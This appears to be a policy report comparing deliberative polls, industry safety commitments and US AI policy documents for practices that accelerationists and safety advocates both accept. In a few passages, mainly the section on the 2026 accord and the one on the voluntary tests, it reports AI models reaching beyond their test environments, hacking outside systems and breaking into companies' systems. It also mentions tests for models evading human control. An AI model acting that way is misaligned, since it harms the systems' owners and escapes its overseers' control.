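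Suppose 800 people in group A and 200 in group B vote on two statements.

| | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone together | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 90% (720 of 800) | 20% (40 of 200) | 76% | 721/802 × 41/202 ≈ 0.18 |
| Statement 2 | 65% (520 of 800) | 60% (120 of 200) | 64% | 521/802 × 121/202 ≈ 0.39 |

Statement 1 would win an ordinary vote, but Statement 2 scores more than twice as high on Polis. Polis's scoring is close to judging a practice by its support in the less favorable camp, and it would suit the dispute over AI's pace if both camps took part.

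The score doesn't reward precision, however. "AI should be safe" would probably beat any statement that named an auditor and a deadline.

### The public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used Polis to write an alternative to the constitution that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. About 1,000 Americans submitted 1,127 statements on how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes. Polis identified two groups, which agreed on most statements but split over whether AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights. The public constitution included neither the statement favoring the common good nor one favoring individual liberty over collective welfare.

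About half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one model on each constitution and found that they did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias in all nine social categories tested.

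The exercise went further than most consultations because the public's text shaped a model. In 2024 Anthropic also took a principle on disability rights from the exercise and added it to Claude 3's constitution. But most of the public's principles describe good conduct in general terms, such as giving balanced information, and few people in either camp would object to them. Participants weren't asked how fast Anthropic should build its next model or who should check it.

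In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) ranked statements by their support across groups, then had GPT-4 turn the shared points into policy clauses. Experts and members of the public revised the draft before a final vote on the policy itself. That vote is better evidence of agreement than support for the original statements, which can be vague, because people could see the specific policy they were voting on.

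### The Habermas Machine

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind had AI write the shared text. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues described their system in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in *Science*. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of public debate.

Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The members criticize that draft, and the system writes a revised version.

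In experiments involving 5,734 people in Britain, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated the AI's statements clearer and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the process. The revised statements gave real weight to critics' objections rather than just restating the majority's view. The researchers got similar results in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population.

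A preference of 56% is only a little better than even, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. The questions were about British public policy, and the participants had no organization to answer to, whereas a lobbyist for Leading the Future or an organizer for PauseAI would have to defend the text to funders and members. An AI mediator might still help the two camps with a first draft, much as Nicholas Carlini helped the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams with theirs, but nobody appears to have tried it.

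### Can citizens stand in for the two camps?

Large majorities of citizens support testing, audits and disclosure, but this doesn't show that accelerationists and safety advocates could agree on them, for three reasons.

Party affiliation is a poor proxy for whether someone is a safety advocate or an accelerationist. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80% of American adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and only 9% wanted development to go as fast as possible with fewer rules. Even if that entire 9% opposed the testing proposal, it would still have had 79% support overall if 87% of everyone else favored it. A sample of 1,202 adults would include about 108 people from the 9%, enough for a rough estimate with a margin of error of nine points. But as of December 2026, no pollster appears to have published support for specific practices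 separately for people who want AI faster and people who want it slower. Polis wouldn't necessarily solve this, because it forms groups around the largest disagreements and could easily include such a small minority in a bigger group.

Even those 108 people might not share the opinions of accelerationist leaders. Someone who likes AI and wants more of it soon hasn't necessarily read Andreessen or invested in an AI company. The Maryland figures are good evidence that a Republican politician could support testing without upsetting most Republican voters, but weak evidence about what the politician's donors would accept.

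Briefings can also sway participants. The Maryland researchers compared testing AI to testing new drugs, a comparison that many accelerationists would reject. Their arguments for testing included the example of people who lost their homes after a program wrongly accused them of fraud, while the arguments against were mostly general. The researchers did not ask about the proposals before the briefing or use a control group, so nobody can tell how much the briefing changed opinions. However, experts from both sides had checked the text, the opposing arguments included a direct rejection of the drug comparison, and each exchange ended with an opposing argument.

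Stanford's polls are open to the opposite suspicion, that they favored AI. Meta helped organize them, chose the countries for the first one and sells AI glasses. In all ten national samples from 2023 to 2025, participants viewed AI's effect on their lives more positively afterward. In the United States in 2025, the share who thought it positive rose from 38% to 47%. This may be because participants learned something true about AI's benefits, or because they spent a weekend with material that made it look useful.

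Stanford defends the process by pointing out that outsiders vet the briefings and that the experts disagree with each other. Reviewers for the forum on agents included the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns for digital rights. The results are a stronger defense. Opposition to glasses that automatically choose what to record rose from 55% to 73%, a shift that a company hoping to sell the feature would not want. The control groups don't settle the matter, because they can show that taking part changed people's minds, but not whether the briefing, the experts or the other participants caused the change.

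People who support a general proposal may not support a specific version of it. In Stanford's 2023 poll, letting a chatbot use past conversations ended with 78% support in the United States if the user knew and could delete the record, and 34% without those conditions. The Maryland testing question did not specify how long a test would take or what it would cost. The Maryland proposals did come from real bills and other official plans, and respondents favored testing after reading that it would slow innovation and raise prices, so they had given cost some consideration. But "slow" could mean two days or six months, and accelerationists and safety advocates disagree most about practices that cause long delays.

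No one had to act on the results, and Meta still decides which recommendations to follow. After outside criticism, the company promised to publish more about how it used the results and to support independent researchers who study the data, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*.

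## What AI companies of both kinds have promised

Since 2023, AI companies that disagree about regulation and the pace of development have signed several of the same documents. The main ones are the White House commitments (2023), the Seoul commitments (2024), the safety chapter of a European code of practice (2025), the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (autumn 2026), and the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (autumn 2026). Only the European code is tied to a law.

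### Who signed and who refused

President Joe Biden's administration obtained the first set of promises in July 2023 from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. Apple became the sixteenth company to join in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

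The companies said they would test models before release, partly with independent experts, and share information about risks with each other and with governments. They also promised to protect the parameters of unreleased models, let outsiders report flaws, mark AI-generated material, publish each model's capabilities and limits, and study AI's risks to society. Any accelerationist could make the eighth promise, to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change. The commitments covered only models more powerful than those already on the market and were to last until regulations on much the same issues came into force.

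In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four joined later. Meta, Elon Musk's company xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu were among the first signers. CSET summarizes the commitments as promises to manage risks effectively, be accountable for developing AI safely, and be transparent to outsiders. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, with thresholds beyond which it considered a risk intolerable. It would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below those thresholds.

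The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet the duties behind the code, which come from the European Union's AI Act. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Google signed while warning that the Act and the code could slow AI in Europe. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

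xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It called other parts of the Act and the code detrimental to innovation and the copyright rules an overreach. This is some of the clearest evidence of practice-level agreement from any company, because xAI separated the safety practices from regulation it disliked and accepted them on their own. Musk is not a typical accelerationist, though. He had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and supported California's SB 1047.

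The signatories of the 2026 accord held views that were much further apart. President Donald Trump signed it on September 29 with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Less than three weeks earlier, Trump had accused people who advocated a slowdown of a conspiracy. The most prominent of them was Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

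Six weeks later, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine companies and nine countries as signers. In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), Stanciuc counted ten companies, including Japan's Sakana AI, but only six countries. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion.

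| Company | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | White House accord, 2026 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | Safety chapter only | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

A missing signature is weak evidence that a company rejects a practice, because a refusal may have more to do with who is asking than with the practice itself. Meta's objection to the European code does not explain why it didn't sign the Paris Call, which nobody can enforce. Google didn't sign the Paris Call either, but it accepted the European code, so it can hardly have found the Paris Call too strict.

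### What the texts require

| Practice | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | EU code, safety chapter, 2025 | White House accord, 2026 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Yes, for models beyond the current frontier | Yes, and "as appropriate" before and during training | Yes | Companies monitor models during training and deployment | Signers will build a common evaluation framework |
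| Security of model weights (trained parameters) | Safeguards against hackers and insiders | Same | Companies set a security goal and meet it | Not among the four layers of control | Not mentioned |
| Published safety framework | No, only a report on each major model | Yes, by February 2025 | Framework goes to the regulator. Companies publish a summary if it is needed to assess or reduce risk. | No | No, but companies disclose capabilities, limits and known risks |
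| Threshold at which development stops | No | Yes, set by each company | Yes, using each company's own criteria | No | No, but companies must be able to shut a model down |
| Outside testing | Yes, in part | Companies consider outside results "as appropriate" | Yes, unless a similar model is already known to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available | An outside auditor or evaluator checks the company's controls | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
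| Incident alerts | Companies share information on risks | Companies "work toward" sharing information | Report to the regulator within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No | Signers commit to information sharing and early warning, without deadlines |

Every text includes some form of testing. Only the Seoul commitments and the European code include a promise to stop, which is the only promise that could directly slow a company down. Both let the company decide how much risk is too much.

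Neither 2026 text covers the security of model weights, which is odd because both camps have a reason to want it. The drafters may simply have been thinking about what models themselves might do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond their test environments, and the accord asks companies to make sure that models don't hack other systems.

The Paris Call's promise of outside testing has the most qualifiers. Developers will support evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that has never let an outsider test its models could say that it is following its existing practice. In stronger language, the signers also commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", with independent third-party evaluation.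 These are standards that national authorities have established or recognized, so the commitment requires nothing of a company whose government has none.

The signers also committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, and recognized the value of sharing timely information on serious incidents. But they set no deadlines for reports, and left open "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The shutdown clause is firmer, because it covers models during training and internal use as well as after release. It requires companies to be able to stop a model, but not to ever do so. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call was too weak, and Stanciuc noted that it set no shared limits on risk.

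Governments can make firmer demands when companies don't have to sign the text. Seven weeks before the Paris meeting, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models (Stanciuc, 2026, in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Texts can also become so vague that violations would be hard to identify. In December, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which followed a meeting with King Charles III and promise a "human-centred approach" to AI (LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

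### What the accord asks of an auditor

The White House accord, whose signers held very different views, describes four layers of control. First, a company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all three.

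The auditor checks whether the company's own controls are working, much as under the Illinois law. A company with weak controls can pass if they work as designed. The accord doesn't require a company to wait for the auditor's verdict before a release. The audit therefore resembles the cheaper one in the earlier illustration, which both the worried and the doubtful person accepted.

The accord also had no deadlines until December 3, when the administration's AI task force and the six companies agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company must hire an outside auditor by December 31, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the internal teams are also due on December 31 and that there is no penalty for missing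 that date.

The agreement has held through one round of added detail, but the hardest details are still unsettled. Avani Desai asked in Fortune who would audit the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Her company sells accredited AI audits, so she has an interest in the answer. But the question is a good one, because a company that can choose its auditor and define the controls can make the audit as easy as it likes.

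### How far companies kept their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scored the sixteen companies that signed the 2023 commitments. It broke the eight promises into specific actions and looked for public evidence that each company had taken them. The average score was a little over half, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

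The eleven companies that scored zero may still have protected their models, because Wang and colleagues could count only what companies had made public. A company has good reason not to describe its defenses. But the public then can't tell whether a company that discloses nothing is being discreet or careless, which is a weakness in the promise itself.

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they had a deadline and required a document. By the end of 2025, twelve of the twenty signers had published a safety framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). xAI released a draft in time for the February 2025 summit, promised a revised version within three months, and published it in August, about three months late.

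*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) then used 65 criteria to compare the twelve documents with risk management in industries where failures can kill people. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice from each of the others would have reached 52%. Nearly all the companies failed to specify the capabilities that would make them pause development, though doing so was close to the center of what they had promised in Seoul. Many therefore kept their promise to publish a framework but left out the commitment that might have burdened them most.

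Companies have also used definitions to explain why a promise did not apply. In 2023 they promised to publish a report on every significant new model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results and said the release was experimental. OpenAI published no report on GPT-4.1 and said it was not a frontier model. Neither explanation is absurd, but each company decided for itself when its promise applied.

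A promise to test has a similar gap if it doesn't specify how thorough the testing must be. On the day Trump and the companies signed the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the emails behind the report showed executives asking for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks.

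### Why companies took promises back

Companies later changed some of their promises, usually because of competition. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to let it relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the decision publicly, and keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's.

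Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped the central promise of its safety framework, which was not to train more capable models until it had adequate protections in place. Anthropic had been the first company to publish such a framework, in 2023. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense to bind the company alone while competitors raced ahead, and that stopping would not have helped anyone. Anthropic promised instead to publish regular reports on risk. It also said it would delay development if it believed both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

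CSET had identified this pressure as a problem for the whole idea of risk thresholds, since a company may feel pushed to release a dangerous model if others will release a similar one anyway. The earlier illustration makes the same point in numbers. The worried person valued a six-month pause at 400 days of progress against a cost of 180, on the assumption that it removed 20% of the risk. Suppose that a company pauses alone and, because its competitors carry on, removes only 2%. The pause is then worth

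20% × 2% × 10,000 = 40 days,

while the company still loses 180 days of its own work. Even someone very afraid of AI might refuse.

This reasoning is respectable, but every company can use it at once. If each waits for the others to stop, none will stop or have broken a promise. A threshold in a shared text could therefore be worth more than the same threshold in one company's framework, provided that each signer can check on the rest. The Seoul commitments were a shared text but gave signers no way to do this. Amodei later tried to provide one when he called for companies to slow down together, with embedded outside evaluators.

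Leading AI companies also signed an accord on protecting elections at the 2024 Munich Security Conference, promising to assess their models for risks and improve the detection of AI-generated material. Many published updates on their progress. The accord expired at the end of the year, and there was no effort to replace it at the next conference (Kraus 2025, in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*).

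### Do the texts only record what companies already do?

The usual complaint about these texts is that, because every company must sign them, they can't require more than the least willing company will accept, which is often what that company already does. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta more or less confirmed this when he described the 2026 agreement as "an accord that the whole industry could come to", in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). On this view, the signatures of opponents show only that no company had to change.

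The complaint fits the Paris Call well, since one of its clauses refers to existing practice, but it fits the Seoul commitments less well. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks before the Seoul summit, so nine of the twelve in METR's comparison came afterward, including those of Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Some of these companies might have written one anyway, but the shared deadline to publish probably prompted others, including some that had shown little interest in doing so.

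Large companies already had the internal checks and outside testers that the accord covers, but a board committee that receives the auditor's reports may be new for some of them. Whether it changes anything will depend on the auditors they hire.

Defenders of voluntary promises also point to their later effects. A public promise gives critics a standard to apply, and they could call xAI's framework late because the company had set its own three-month deadline. CSET argued that agreed best practices can help clarify what counts as "reasonable care" when someone sues over harm, so a promise may matter in court even if no statute mentions it. CSET also proposed a secure line for employees to tell the government when a company's actions don't match its commitments.

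Lawmakers have turned several promises into duties:

- SB 53 requires large developers in California to publish a safety framework and follow it, which they had promised to do in Seoul.
- California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 requires large providers to put hidden marks in the images, video and audio their systems generate. The companies had promised the White House to develop such marks a year earlier.
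- Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to tell the government how they had tested them and secured their weights. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

The final example shows that a promise can become binding and still not last. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser, also said the G7 group of rich democracies had "built heavily upon" the 2023 commitments in its own code of conduct, Kraus reported. That code is voluntary too.

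None of these laws includes the promise to stop, and SB 53 lets each company set its own thresholds. Lawmakers have mostly enacted the promises that are easiest for companies to keep, so the fact that some promises became law doesn't fully answer the complaint.

Voluntary promises can also substitute for laws. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. Duball described it as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump continues to oppose. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the danger.

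The signers disagreed about whether the accord was enough. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety and treated the matter as settled, while Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo had a similar disagreement in 2024 about what should follow their transparency proposal. Sacks and Amodei could still support the same auditors, because Sacks could hope they might make a law unnecessary and Amodei could hope they might lead to one.

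## Safety measures in accelerationist policy documents

The programs that accelerationists write for themselves are better evidence of what they would choose than a president's accord, which companies sign partly because a president asks them to. Two of the most important programs, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and the legislative proposals of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, contain measures that safety organizations had been requesting.

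The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) is mainly a program for accelerating AI, with quicker permits for data centers, wider use of AI in government and exports of American AI to allies. According to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*, the plan's primary staff drafter was Dean Ball, who had written the transparency proposal with Daniel Kokotajlo nine months earlier. Some of the plan's overlap with safety advocates may therefore come from one official who knew their arguments well. But Trump adopted the plan as his own policy and launched it at a summit whose hosts included All-In, a podcast that David Sacks co-hosts.

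### What the Action Plan contains

The plan assigns CAISI, the government's model-testing center, to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The center would work with developers, but no company has to submit a model. It would also examine Chinese models for backdoors and foreign influence. The administration reasoned that because America leads in AI, the dangers in American models will soon appear in its adversaries' models.

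The administration acknowledged that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood". It proposed a program at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to study interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), control, and robustness against attempts to make a model fail. It said the research was needed because the armed forces can't rely on unpredictable systems. A safety advocate would want the same research to catch a model with hidden aims.

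Safety advocates and accelerationists agree less on incident response. The administration wanted emergency teams to prepare for AI failures that disrupt critical services, and agencies to "encourage" the sharing of information about vulnerabilities. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report serious incidents to the state, but the administration's plan includes no such requirement.

On export controls, the administration proposed using location features in advanced chips to check that the chips aren't in hostile countries, monitoring more closely where exported chips end up, and restricting the components of chipmaking machines as well as the machines.

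### What Andreessen Horowitz would accept

In February 2025 Matt Perault, head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, wanted regulators to stay far away from model development, according to Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025). That April the firm called transparency mandates unconstitutional and uniquely harmful to startups, according to Axios' *Little tech counters AI transparency mandates* (2025).

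Both positions had softened somewhat by the time Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, a nine-point program. It suggests that a technical federal office could test models for abilities that threaten national security, such as helping with weapons of mass destruction and "the ability to evade human control", the danger central to many safety advocates' case.

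The firm still doubted some of the danger, arguing that AI adds no new cybersecurity risk because it helps attackers and defenders alike. That would be true only if defenders adopted AI as quickly as attackers did, and rural hospitals and small utilities may not.

On transparency, the firm proposed a list of "AI model facts", like a nutrition label. Developers of the more powerful models would state:

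- who built the model;
- when they released it and what period its training data covers;
- its intended uses, and the kinds of input and output it handles;
- its languages;
- its terms of service or license.

SB 53 already requires most of this from frontier developers, along with the risk summaries that the firm left out. No one could tell from the items on the list whether a model is dangerous. The firm also wants Congress, not the states, to regulate how companies develop models.

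Leading the Future, the accelerationists' political network, campaigns mainly for a single national framework to replace state laws. Anton Leicht, a policy writer who favors a deal between the camps, doubted that such frameworks were serious. In *Failing the Future*, he described earlier accelerationist proposals as often "selective endorsements" of ideas from the pro-regulation side. If he is right, the camps overlap because accelerationists picked the safety measures they disliked least. They still agree on those measures, but that is little evidence of what accelerationists would propose unprompted.

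### Compared with what safety groups requested

The White House had asked for suggestions in February 2025, and several safety organizations replied. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) asked the White House to "preserve and reaffirm" the existing framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) wanted it strengthened. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025) asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, so that the institute could keep the White House informed about AI's biological and cyber capabilities.

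| Practice | Trump administration | Andreessen Horowitz | Safety advocates | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Condition of federal research funding, with enforcement | No proposal | Keep the framework (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security) or strengthen it (NTI) | Same practice |
| Government testing of frontier models | Yes, with developers' cooperation | Yes, by a technical federal office | Keep the testing institute (ARI) | Same practice while testing is voluntary |
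| Interpretability research | DARPA program | More public money for AI research in general | Welcomed the program (ARI) | Same practice |
| Incidents | Response teams and voluntary sharing | Antitrust exemption so companies can share information on cybercrime | Duty to report, as in SB 53 | Same words, different content |
| Transparency | No duty to publish risks | Basic facts about each model | Safety frameworks and risk assessments, as in SB 53 | Same words, different content |
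| Chip export controls | Stricter enforcement, but some sales to China | No proposal | Many want fewer sales to China | Same words, different content |
| Power to hold back a release | Rejects mandatory licensing | No proposal | Supporters of SB 1047 wanted one | Conflict |

Safety advocates mostly liked these parts of the plan. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was "particularly excited" about the testing of frontier models, but thought the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out (*Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, 2025). Leicht wrote in *The Devil You Know* that the plan "genuinely delivers on some safety-relevant topics", though not enough to satisfy safety advocates. He saw some value in the administration having produced this document and not the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*.

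People who wanted faster AI development read the AI Action Plan differently. *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* (2025), from the free-market think tank R Street, presented the plan as a roadmap for unleashing private innovation and beating China.

ARI compared the plan's proposals for evaluating AI to the Food and Drug Administration's drug approvals. The comparison is poor, because a drug company can't sell a drug that fails, while nothing in the plan lets an evaluator stop a model. If ARI expected evaluators to approve models and accelerationists expected them only to advise, the two groups were welcoming different policies.

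### DNA synthesis screening

A biologist orders synthetic DNA by sending a genetic sequence to a company, which builds the molecule and ships it. In screening, the company compares the sequence with those of dangerous microbes and toxins and verifies that the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA.

Safety advocates want suppliers to screen orders for biological material because AI could help someone with little training plan a biological attack. That person would still need to order physical material, which gives the supplier a chance to refuse. The administration gave much the same reason, saying it expected AI to bring cures and new industries but also "new pathways for malicious actors" to make pathogens.

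Accelerationists also have reason to like screening because it requires no changes to the AI model. The burden falls on DNA companies and laboratories, so screening barely slows AI progress. In the earlier illustration, c would be close to zero, so even the doubtful person would accept screening for a small benefit.

President Biden's administration published a framework in 2024 for screening orders of synthetic DNA. Federally funded researchers were to buy synthetic DNA, and machines for making it, only from companies that attested to following the framework. Starting in October 2026, it would have required companies to check sequences as short as 50 letters, down from 200, making it harder to hide a dangerous gene by ordering it in pieces. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

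The Action Plan, published shortly before that deadline, went further than Biden's framework. The government would enforce the rule instead of relying on attestation, and DNA companies would share data so that a customer refused by one company couldn't go to another.

An accelerationist administration had asked for more than its predecessor, but the 90-day deadline for a new framework passed in August 2025 without one. According to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025), officials expected to carry out the whole plan within six to twelve months, or by July 2026 at the latest. Trump's June 2026 executive order on advanced AI covered hacking but not biology.

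The proposal covers only institutions that receive federal research money, so even with better enforcement, a privately funded buyer could still use a company that doesn't screen. Both camps want dangerous orders stopped, but the government missed its own deadline, and apparently neither camp cared enough to make the government meet it.

### CAISI

In October 2024 more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits, including OpenAI and Anthropic, sent Congress a letter asking it to write the AI Safety Institute into law before the end of the year. The Biden administration had created the institute without an act of Congress, so a later president could abolish it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) organized the letter with the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, and both industry and safety groups signed it. Congress did not pass the legislation.

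Trump's administration kept the institute but took "safety" out of its name in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Action Plan then gave it many tasks, including testing models, writing evaluation guidelines for other agencies, helping set security standards for data centers and recruiting leading researchers.

In September 2026, Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), and CAISI changed names again, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

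ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, described how weak the center had become by November. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The administration had hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The center had stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

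People who disagree about the pace of AI development agree that the US AI testing center should exist, but they disagree about its powers. Safety advocates want it to publish its findings, and some want testing to be compulsory. The administration wants voluntary cooperation and closer control of the center. In October it planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and funding.

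### The voluntary tests of 2026

Trump dropped an order on testing advanced models a few hours before he was due to sign it on May 21, 2026, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns (BGR (2026)). He said he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of" America's lead (binarybreakaway (2026), *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). He signed a weaker version on June 2.

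Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the process works as follows:

1. Several agencies develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it and so count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.
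4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can strengthen their defenses early.

The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. In the earlier illustration, a compulsory 30-day wait was enough to lose the doubtful person's support. Under the order, a developer can decline government review, or allow it while the developer's own staff finish their tests, so the 30 days need not cause any delay.

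The order doesn't name CAISI, whose parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is only one of the offices that the lead agencies consult. NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The service warned that the new arrangement could miss risks if major developers declined to take part, the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or the review was too short.

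On August 3, a few weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems, the administration announced that it had finished the framework for these tests (Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). But it didn't disclose the document, the measurements or a starting date (Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders couldn't tell whether the agreement on testing still held once the details were settled.

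The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA's director would both set the standard and judge models against it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposed that federally funded research centers, which don't take money from AI developers, assess the tests, and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. Neither change would give anyone a veto over releases, so an accelerationist could accept both, though they would add some time.

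### Does the reason matter?

The administration justified most of these measures by rivalry with China or by national security, and said little about AI escaping its developers' control. The overlap with safety advocates could therefore be a coincidence, but Sunstein's theory allows people to agree on a practice for different reasons, and the stated reasons here were fairly similar. ARI defended the AI Safety Institute as a protection for national security, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called biosecurity a good investment for national security and the market. Both groups may have chosen the arguments most likely to persuade Trump's officials, but anyone would agree that an engineered pandemic would threaten national security.

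Each side's reason for supporting a measure matters more when the details have to be settled. In DNA screening, both sides fear the same event, so they want companies to check the same sequences. In model testing, however, security officials worry about what a model could do for an enemy, so they measure hacking and keep the results classified. Safety advocates also worry about whether a model deceives its own developers, and they want the public to know. The Congressional Research Service saw the president's June order as part of a continuing shift from safety, meaning the alignment of AI with human values, to security against outside threats. Andreessen Horowitz's suggestion to test whether models can evade human control is closer to what safety advocates want than the order is.

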